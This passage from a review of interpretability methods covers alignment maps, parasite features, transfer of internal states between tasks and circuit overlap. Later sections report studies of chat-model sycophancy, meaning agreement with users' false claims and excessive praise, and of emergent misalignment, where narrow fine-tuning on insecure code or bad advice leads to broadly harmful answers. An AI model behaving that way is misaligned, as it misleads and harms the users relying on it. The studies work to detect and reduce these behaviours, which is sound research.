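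The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps came close to 100% only once training was complete.

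Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. In practice, though, training may not find a map even when a proof shows that one exists, and a map that fits its training pairs may not work on new ones. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences, the IIA was low.

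Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement one. Geiger and colleagues' own example is a small circuit for the equality task. It compares the first pair of objects, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and passes that answer on. It never compares the second pair. But the answer is 1 exactly when the two comparisons agree, so a translation can calculate the second comparison's result from the first's and the answer. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares both pairs, although setting the first comparison by hand requires rewriting two of the circuit's mechanisms at once.

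They respond by separating implementing an algorithm from explaining behaviour. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the translation gives complete control over it. But we usually want to explain more than a fixed list of answers, so they propose judging a map by whether it helps predict what the system will do with inputs we have not tried. Suppose a child has solved the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. If the explanation is good, a child who can tell up from down should also manage with arrows. A map that relies on states foreign to the system's own workings probably won't help us make such predictions.

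By this answer, the non-linear maps for random networks are worthless because they failed on new names. The answer also supports starting with linear maps, because later layers can easily read linear information, but it doesn't make linearity a rule. Geiger and his co-authors expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

### Parasite features

Keeping the map linear does not solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions. One is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The other is a steering direction, which changes the output predictably, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. A parasite feature is a link between the two that exists only in the alignment map.

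The mechanism is clearest from the form of a one-dimensional swap:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

The map measures the difference between the source and base states along a reading direction r, then moves the base state by that amount along a writing direction w. A rotation requires r and w to be the same direction, but a general invertible linear map lets them differ, so it can read gender along r and write mostly along the direction that controls the verb.

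The theorem states when this will succeed. The two directions must exist and must not be parallel, and the following inequality must hold:

gap / spread > (max + steering threshold) / (2 × discriminative threshold)

The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The gap is the smallest distance from any state to the point where the steering direction takes effect. The max is the farthest any state lies along the steering direction.

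In an invented example, masculine subjects lie between −1.2 and −1 along the discriminative direction, and feminine ones between 1 and 1.2. Every state lies between −3 and −2 along the steering direction, where the model chooses a singular verb below −1 and a plural verb above 1. The spread is 0.2, the gap is 1 and the max is 3, so the inequality becomes 5 > 2, and the map can multiply differences in gender by any factor between 2 and 5. With a factor of 3, copying from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the state by at least 6, to 3 or above, and the verb becomes plural. Copying between two sentences about men moves the state by at most 0.6, so the verb stays singular.

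The inequality doesn't depend on whether the model uses gender to choose a verb. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary copy of an English model that has one extra neuron. The neuron records gender but has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. A map can still combine that neuron with the direction for number and make gender appear to control the verb.

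They then tried the task on real models. The made-up rule gives "The man next to the counter" a singular verb and "The woman next to the counter" a plural one. Their maps rotate the activation and then apply a linear transformation to just two of the rotated dimensions, so they are only slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS uses. In Qwen2-1.5b, at the best layer, the swap raised the probability of the verb form the rule predicts, relative to the other form, by a factor of about 17. An ordinary rotation raised it by a factor of about 8. In GPT-2 medium, the factors were about 13 for the rotation and 12 for the more flexible map. English has no such rule, so rotations can also succeed without reflecting anything about the language. The researchers prove a version of their theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions because a rotation cannot amplify a difference.

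The made-up task does no harm, because nobody would propose that a model follows its rule. The carry in two-digit addition is a more serious case, because it looked like a plausible variable. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible maps succeeded. If the model follows the carry algorithm, copying the absence of a carry into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the swaps usually had the expected effect.

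Sutter and colleagues found three signs that this was a parasite:

- **Removing the subspace hardly mattered.** Without the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, Llama's accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave 99.12%.
- **The same method worked for absurd rules.** The researchers could also train maps in which the carry changed the sum by any chosen amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every one of them was at least 96.6% accurate.
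- **The inputs were in the wrong place.** For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the model's ordinary states already lie in the region that produces the matching output. For the carry, the ordinary states lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

The removal result alone would be weak evidence, because other components can compensate. The results with the absurd rules are harder to explain in another way. But these findings don't rule out a state for the carry in Llama, which may store one non-linearly or elsewhere. The researchers also rely on an informal idea of when two directions are "causally independent", giving sufficient conditions but no definition.

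Parasite features complicate the proposal to judge maps by how well they generalise. In another task, the researchers made the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" counted as opposites. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, and the swaps still made the target label 37 times more probable. Success on new words is therefore not enough to validate a map. A wider test is whether the algorithm also predicts the model's ordinary behaviour. The gender rule fails this test because it predicts that the model will write "the woman are". The algorithm with the carry gives the correct sum every time, so it passes, and only further interventions could expose the problem.

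### Several explanations for one network

The methods described so far can lead researchers to credit a network with an algorithm it does not follow, or with several algorithms at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation.

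In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, two different algorithms for XOR both had alignments with perfect IIA, and each algorithm fitted several different sets of neurons. Starting from the network instead of the algorithm didn't identify a single explanation either. Many different circuits reproduced XOR without error, and each circuit had several valid interpretations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are sixteen pairs of base and source for a single variable, and an alignment can easily pass by luck. Larger tasks give more chances to rule out candidate algorithms, as Alpaca's price comparisons did for two of the four proposed. But there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try.

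Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If it only has to predict the network's behaviour or help to control it, several explanations can coexist, which is close to the view of Geiger and colleagues. For shared states, having several explanations matters when they disagree about what is shared. Two algorithms for locating the Eiffel Tower might look up the city differently but agree that one state for the city feeds all twelve answers. Showing that an alternative without such a state fails is then more useful than finding the single correct algorithm.

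### How far swaps push a network from its normal states

Grant and colleagues also measured how far common intervention methods push activations outside their natural range. They tested DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patching along the average difference between two groups of inputs. For each method, they compared activations before and after the intervention using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations. This was true even of the simplest method, which moves a state along a single direction, although such methods can be very accurate at changing behaviour.

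Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed that distance is a poor guide to whether a swap is misleading. In the invented lookup table, the altered state for "bat" is 0.28 away from the original, one-fifth of the 1.41 between any two natural states, but it produces a different word. Parasite features can be even harder to spot, because the steering direction may be active on some ordinary inputs. The swap may then produce a state that the network reaches naturally, but from other inputs.

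### Controls for a sound test

Each failure suggests a control that would have caught it.

| Control | What it guards against | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the alignment map on some names, numbers and wordings, and test it on others | A map that has memorised its training pairs | Non-linear maps that failed on new names |
| Fit the same kind of map to the network with random weights | A map that does the algorithm's work itself | Perfect scores on untrained Pythia models |
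| Fit the same kind of map to a rule the network does not follow | A map that joins unrelated directions | Gender controlling verbs, or a carry that adds 7 |
| Swap the whole component as well as the subspace | A route that ordinary runs do not use | The MLP layer in GPT-2 small |
| Remove the subspace, and compare with random subspaces of the same size | A state that can change the answer but does not normally produce it | The carry in Llama 3.1 8B |
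| Compare altered states with natural ones | Effects that occur only outside the normal range | The network that copies a number |
| Test algorithms that have no shared state | Agreement that several explanations would predict | XOR |
| Test the network on combinations that were absent from its training | Separate entries that feed one subspace | The invented lookup table |

The last control, testing new combinations, is the only one in the table that does not involve changing or modelling the network's internals, and the lookup table fails it. The lookup table would pass the removal test, because deleting its five-dimensional subspace silences the first sound of every string. Its altered states also stay close to natural ones. But new combinations alone would not expose the false carry, because Llama adds unfamiliar numbers correctly. A test of sharing needs evidence that different inputs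 reach the state by a common mechanism and that the network uses the state to produce its answers.

In the Eiffel Tower example, researchers could learn a subspace for the city from questions about fifty landmarks, then test it on fifty others with new wordings. They would also try training the same kind of map to make the city control something irrelevant, such as whether the answer is in capital letters. If that worked equally well, the original score would mean little. They would then remove the subspace and check whether the model could still place the landmarks. Because they probably cannot check everything in the model's training text, they could also invent a landmark, whose city the model cannot have memorised, state the city in the prompt, and test whether the same subspace carries the answer.

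## Whether a state found in one task controls another

A subspace can pass every check on the task where researchers found it and still be used only for that task. The most direct test of whether it is shared is to learn the subspace on one task, freeze it, and see whether swapping its contents also controls the answers in another.

### The transfer test

Take two kinds of question about landmarks. City questions ask where a landmark is, and language questions ask what people nearby speak. To test whether one state serves both, a researcher would:

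1. Use DAS on city questions to learn a subspace at one layer and token position.
2. Freeze the subspace.
3. Take pairs of language questions about other landmarks, and swap the contents of the frozen subspace between them at the same layer and position.
4. Repeat the swaps with a subspace learned on language questions, a random subspace of the same size, and a subspace learned on an unrelated task.

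The subspace from the language questions shows the best result any subspace of that size is likely to achieve on those questions. The random subspace shows how much a swap achieves by chance. If the city subspace had an IIA of 0.80, the language subspace 0.90 and the random one 0.10, the city subspace would achieve (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 88%, of the possible improvement over the random one. Parasite features, which link unrelated directions, are one reason to include a subspace from an unrelated task.

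In a stricter version, the source comes from one task and the base from the other. Suppose the activation along some direction is 5 for Paris and 1 for Rome in city questions, but 1 for Paris and 5 for Rome in language questions. If we copy the Colosseum's value of 5 from one language question into another about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes from "French" to "Italian". The direction therefore passes the test within one task, although the two tasks use opposite codes. If we copy from a city question about the Colosseum instead, we insert a 1 and the answer stays "French", so the direction fails the stricter test.

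Two tasks can also use directions that are only partly aligned. Suppose the cosine of the angle between them is c, and the two prompts differ only along the second task's direction. A swap along the first task's direction then produces c² of the full change, because it transfers a fraction c of the difference, and only a fraction c of that movement lies along the second task's direction. A cosine of 0.8 therefore gives 64% of the change, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 25%.

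### Every task against every other

With more than two tasks, researchers can learn a subspace on each and test it on all the others. The IIAs in this table are invented, and the mayor questions ask which city's mayor would have a say in repainting the landmark.

| Subspace learned on | Tested on city | Tested on mayor | Tested on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mayor | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
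| Language | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Nothing (random) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The diagonal gives each subspace's score on its own task. City and mayor questions transfer both ways, which suggests that they use the same state. Transfer between city and language questions works in only one direction, because a city determines its language but a state that separates French from Italian can't separate Paris from Lyon.

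Asymmetry can have other causes. If the model had also memorised the languages spoken near famous landmarks, swapping the city state would leave that memorised route in place, so the city subspace would do badly on language questions even though the model uses the city state for both tasks. A subspace learned on language questions might cover both routes and still work on city questions. One task may also give DAS less to learn from, in which case that task's score on the diagonal should be low too.

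### One square of an Othello board

An early experiment of this general kind used the Othello network described earlier, which learned to make legal moves from lists of moves alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network tracked the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

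To change one square, such as E6, from white to black, they adjusted the activation at the latest move until the probe read the disc there as black. The next layer partly undid the change, because it also drew on unaltered activations from earlier moves, so they repeated the adjustment after each layer until the last.

A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so changing the colour of one disc can make moves legal or illegal along any line through its square. When the researchers altered the network's internal state to represent a changed board, its predictions changed to fit that board. One state therefore affects many possible answers, whatever sequence of moves led to it.

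This experiment used a flexible non-linear map, which can be a problem, but the researchers trained it only to read the board, not to produce particular moves. The change in the moves is therefore independent evidence. Still, every output was an Othello move, so the experiment tested whether the state is shared across positions in one task.

### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

English has many constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object of "ate" ("what" or "the gazelle") comes before the verb instead of after it. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place after "ate" a gap. According to many theories of grammar, people process such sentences in similar ways, although the sentences look different.

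*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models use shared structure across seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts (sentences of the form "It was the gazelle that ..."). Each example paired two sentences, such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs a word such as "him". Swapping the model's internal state from the first sentence into the second should make the model expect a full stop.

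The researchers used DAS on Pythia, a family of open models, to learn a single direction from one construction, and then applied that direction to the others. For instance, a direction learned on questions might make the model treat "It was clear that the man liked" as complete. They scored each swap by how much it raised the odds of the continuation that fitted the source, relative to the one that fitted the base. In another version, they trained on six constructions and tested on the seventh.

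The experiment used two controls. The first was subject–verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are", which spans a similar distance but is unrelated to whether the sentence contains a gap. The second compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't. Its sentences could continue with a full stop or "him", as the filler–gap sentences could, so a direction that only promoted full stops would have worked on them too.

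In single-clause sentences, transfer to unseen filler–gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position from the filler onwards. It was stronger still when the fillers matched in animacy, so a direction learned on "who" worked better on other sentences about people than on sentences about things. Theories of these constructions don't usually give animacy a role, so the shared state is less abstract than they suggest.

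Transfer was asymmetric when every pair of constructions was tested in both directions. Some constructions were sources, whose directions worked in many others, and some were sinks, which responded well to directions found elsewhere. Rarer constructions tended to be sinks, and common ones tended, less strongly, to be sources. Boguraev and colleagues propose that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rarer, similar ones. The exceptions fit this proposal if similarity matters as much as frequency. Relative clauses are common but differ from the other constructions in several ways, and their directions transferred poorly. However, the pattern comes from only seven constructions, and their frequencies were taken from a separate collection of English text. Changing the frequencies in a model's training data would test the explanation more directly.

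Transfer between clauses was weak. A direction from single-clause sentences worked on the opening words of a two-clause sentence, before the wording distinguishes the two kinds. It stopped working at the first verb and recovered gradually towards the second. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a follow-up on how models learn these constructions, summarises the earlier result as a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

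Davies's question of how much sharing is enough remains open. Boguraev and colleagues say it is unsettled how causally systematic a behaviour must be to count as following a rule. They add that the relevant categories may be fuzzy in people too.

### Months that the model adds like numbers

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle at the token where a month's name appears. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converting 14 into February, rather than by moving round the circle.

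The researchers studied months, weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6 + 8 =", and ran DAS separately on each. In the three cyclic tasks, swaps at the last token just before the layer 18 MLP could change the starting point or the amount added with over 95% accuracy. Just after the MLP, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swaps of the answer began to work. Plain addition showed a similar pattern. But two tasks could use the same layer without using the same state, so they also swapped states between tasks.

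Copying the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February, because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, copying produced the expected month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without it. The success rate was also at least 40% for weekdays and hours.

Swaps in the other direction are more revealing. When the researchers copied the state from "six months after August" into a sum, the model answered 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases and never named a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because questions about months never need the hundreds digit. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying their states into a sum made the model output different numbers, so those states cannot have held only the finished answer.

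The same swaps also show where some mistakes come from. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. Copying the state from a wrongly answered months question into a sum made the model output the correct total for the months question (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

These swaps used a subspace that combined the dimensions learned on both tasks, so they were not a pure test of a frozen subspace. A further experiment came closer by training probes on plain sums only. Each pair of probes placed the total on a circle of a certain size, much as a clock places 3:00 and 15:00 at the same point. The sizes that worked were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks, years or days. The researchers used these directions to set the total in the other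 tasks. In "four months after March", for example, they could replace the total of 7 with 6 and expect June instead of July.

The answers shifted towards the chosen targets in all the tasks, but only when the researchers made the inserted signal ten times its normal size. They take this as a sign that these directions alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 does much of the adding, and removing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. The study covers only one model and questions that count forwards, so it doesn't show how Llama works out which month comes four months before July.

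### Searching a list

Suppose a prompt lists objects and then asks for the fruit. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in Llama-70B that attend to the item that fits the description. Since a head's query determines what it attends to, they asked whether the query at the end of the prompt carries the description "is a fruit".

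To test this, they copied the queries of selected heads from a prompt that asked for the fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for the vehicle. If the queries carry the description of what to find, the model should name the fruit in the new list. They chose the heads using questions about object categories, then kept the same heads for other kinds of description.

| Kind of description | Share of swaps that produced the predicted item |
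|---|---|
| Category of object, as in "fruit" | 0.863 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 |
| The country a landmark is in | 0.576 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 |

So the model uses the same heads for many descriptions that depend on meaning, but not for rhyme. The swap also worked when the two prompts had different formats or were in different languages. It still worked 80% of the time when the source list contained no fruit, so the queries do not simply carry the source's answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model choose an item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

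The researchers also compared six tasks that use a description in different ways. Heads chosen on one selection task, such as naming the *first* or *last* item that fits, usually worked on the other selection tasks. Heads chosen on counting partly worked for selection, but heads chosen on selection failed for counting. The researchers suggest that counting uses some of the same machinery as selection but also needs more.

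Disabling the selection heads lowered accuracy on naming one item to 22.5%, while disabling the heads chosen for counting lowered accuracy on counting only to 89.8%. Disabling the same number of random heads left accuracy at 97% or more on every task.

Tasks that used the same attention heads did not always share the contents of those heads. The heads for "first" and "last" questions worked on other selection tasks, but queries copied from those questions did not transfer well. The researchers think these queries mix the description with information about the task.

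The most surprising failure came from putting the question before the list, which reduced transfer almost to zero. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that fit. To test this, the researchers made sure only one item carried a mark, which they copied from a separate prompt where that item was the right answer. The model then chose that item, although it fitted neither the question in the base prompt nor the one in the source prompt. The copied mark had little effect when the question came after the list. The model can therefore use different states for the same request depending on the order of the prompt, so testing each task with a single template could make transfer look better or worse than it is.

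### Reused sums and shared languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for internal states that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses across tasks. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million units, called features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. They then suppressed or inserted features in Haiku itself to see what changed.

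One feature becomes active when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and contributes to an answer ending in 5. It was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one astronomical table, the model had to predict the end of a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a list of references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

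When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature is an entry in a lookup table of one-digit sums, but the model uses it in many tasks.

The researchers ran similar experiments with prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They took replacement features for the operation and the word from English prompts and inserted them in all three languages.

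| What they replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operation, "opposite" | "Synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| The word, "small" | "Hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The researchers could change each part without changing the others, as we would expect if the model combined three separate states. But the first replacement needed six times the feature's normal strength, which is beyond the range of ordinary activations. Sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

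To test more than a few prompts, the researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and larger in Haiku than in a smaller model. The shared features still connected more strongly to output words in English than in other languages.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successful ones. The experiments therefore show that Haiku reuses some states across contexts and languages, but not how often.

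### Flattery, agreement and praise

A question about arithmetic has a right answer, so an algorithm can predict exactly what a swap should do. Dispositions, such as a chat assistant's tendency to flatter its users, are harder to test. Researchers usually compute the average activation for responses that show the behaviour, subtract the average for responses that don't, and add a multiple of the resulting direction to the model's activations as it runs, which is called steering. If one state drives two behaviours, steering with the direction found for one should also change the other.

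Researchers use "sycophancy" for both agreeing with a user's mistakes and praising the user excessively. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these behaviours share a state, and compared them with genuine agreement, where the user is right. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own, including arithmetic problems where, for example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. The table gives the effect of steering in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

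| Model | Direction | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

There is good evidence that praise and agreement are separate. Sycophantic and genuine agreement are harder to separate with these figures, because the unsteered model already agreed with the correct claims and almost never with the incorrect ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Adding a single "agree more" direction would also have raised sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed at its maximum, and subtracting it would have lowered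 genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

Better evidence comes from a harder set of questions about popular misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. On these questions, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected one. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The directions for the two kinds of agreement also separate in later layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The model seems to represent agreement in general first, and only later whether the claim is true.

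Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement further, into factual and opinion cases. In the factual cases, a user repeats a false claim after the assistant has corrected it. In the opinion cases, the user presses a strongly held view after the assistant has taken a neutral position. The researchers trained probes to detect when the assistant gave in, then tested each probe on both types. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic response above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance.

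| Probe trained on | Gemma-3-12B, factual | Gemma-3-12B, opinion | Llama-3.1-8B, factual | Llama-3.1-8B, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion cases | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Steering showed the same contrast between the two models. In Gemma, the two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each changed both types of sycophancy by 63 to 82 points. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. Steering with the matching direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while the other direction changed them by 11 and 19.

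Using two separate directions reduced sycophancy in Llama more than using one combined direction. The lowest rates the researchers could reach without degrading its responses too much were 9% for factual cases and 7% for opinions with separate directions, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined one. Baez and colleagues warn that their two datasets may still differ in incidental ways. Even so, whether two behaviours share a state can depend on the model, so a result from Gemma can't be assumed to hold for Llama.

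### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A chat model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training strengthens a state that many kinds of bad behaviour share.

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a direction for misalignment from each of several models fine-tuned on different datasets, and found that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that the directions were similar because all the datasets consisted of requests for advice. They added datasets of code and found that the similarity holds only for some datasets.

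| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

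The last row is the most informative because the content was the same and only the format differed. Li and colleagues also ran a transfer test on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but instead removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. They did not test removing a random direction, so some of the rise may be due to general disruption. But if both models used the same direction for misalignment, we would expect the rate to fall.

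Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives evidence for another kind of shared state, one that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B twice on identical responses, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. The difference between the activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The subspace for code overlapped with the other three about as much as they overlapped with one another.

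Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Inserting the shared subspace into the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These are strong results with good controls, but they come from one model. Removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread of misbehaviour.

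The two studies are compatible. Nadaf measured how the model represents a reckless speaker before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues measured how the activations of fine-tuned models differ when the models misbehave. Nadaf also found that fine-tuned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, but all of these models had learned from bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Li and colleagues also found high similarity within that group.

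Other work from 2026 gives reasons for caution about a single cause. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and thirteen training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that superficial features of the data, such as response length, strongly affected the results, and that some previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently track behaviour during training. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports moderate to high overlap between the changes that narrow fine-tuning makes to activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

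### What success and failure license

If a subspace found in one task and then frozen also controls a second task, and control interventions have no such effect, researchers can conclude that the later layers use a state there to produce both sets of answers. This conclusion is stronger when the two tasks have different outputs, because a finished answer could transfer between two wordings of one question but could not turn "six months after August" into 14. A successful swap between tasks also shows that both tasks give the state the same values.

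A state found in one task can control another even if the two tasks reach it by different mechanisms. Separate stored entries can feed one subspace, as in the invented lookup table for three-letter strings, so researchers also need to test what happens earlier in the network or try inputs that are new to the network. Success across two tasks is a reason to predict that the state will also control an untested third task, but it does not show that it will.

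A failed transfer supports a narrower conclusion than a successful one, namely that this subspace does not control the second task at this layer and position, with this wording. The model may represent the shared state elsewhere or in a form that the subspace misses, or it may have a second way to reach the answer. Transfer collapsed even between prompts for the same task when the order of a question and a list was reversed.

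A failed transfer is informative if the model does the second task well and a subspace learned on that task works at the same place in the network. If transfer then fails in both directions, researchers can conclude that the tasks use separable states there, and that correcting one would probably leave the other unchanged. The tasks may still share an earlier state, as sycophantic and genuine agreement seem to do. To show that two tasks share nothing, researchers would have to rule out a shared state at every layer and position and for every kind of map, which none of these studies attempts.

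## Whether tasks that share parts share an algorithm

Copying a state from one task into another requires a guess about what the state contains, but counting shared parts does not. A researcher can find the components that each of two tasks depends on and count the ones they share, without knowing what any of them does. Even if two tasks depend on the same attention heads, the model may not solve both with the same algorithm, because one component can do different work in different tasks. Different sets of components can also do the same work, so two tasks may share an algorithm without sharing components.

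### Extracting a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit by hand, through repeated rounds of path patching. Comparing many tasks calls for a faster procedure. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used one with four steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. For "47 + 63 =", this is another sum. For a true-or-false expression, it is the same expression with one word changed so that its value flips.
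2. Estimate how much patching each component from the corrupted run would change the log-probability of the right answer.
3. Keep the 10% of components that rank highest for that prompt.
4. Do this for 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consists of the components that reached the top 10% on at least half of them.

The estimate in step 2 is a form of attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient. If patching would change an activation by (2, −1) and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), the estimated change in the log-probability of the right answer is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2, which would cut the probability to about 30% of its former value.

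This goes wrong when the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation even though a larger change would affect the output. Li and Subramani therefore used two refinements. Integrated gradients, an older method that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined with attribution patching, averages the gradient over several points (five in this study) on the line between the clean and corrupted inputs. Relevance patching computes the gradient with modified rules that treat some quantities, such as the attention pattern, as constants.

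### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit consists of MLP 0 and heads 1, 2 and 3, and another of MLP 0, MLP 5 and heads 2, 3 and 9, they share three parts out of six, so the index is 0.5. Two circuits that each contain a random tenth of a large network would share about 1% of the network's parts and together cover about 19%, so their index would be about 0.05.

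The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 parts that lies inside a circuit of 40 scores 0.25. Some researchers therefore also divide the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 in this case.

### Names and colours in GPT-2

An early comparison made counting shared parts look promising. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect-object task with one about coloured objects. A prompt in the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is.

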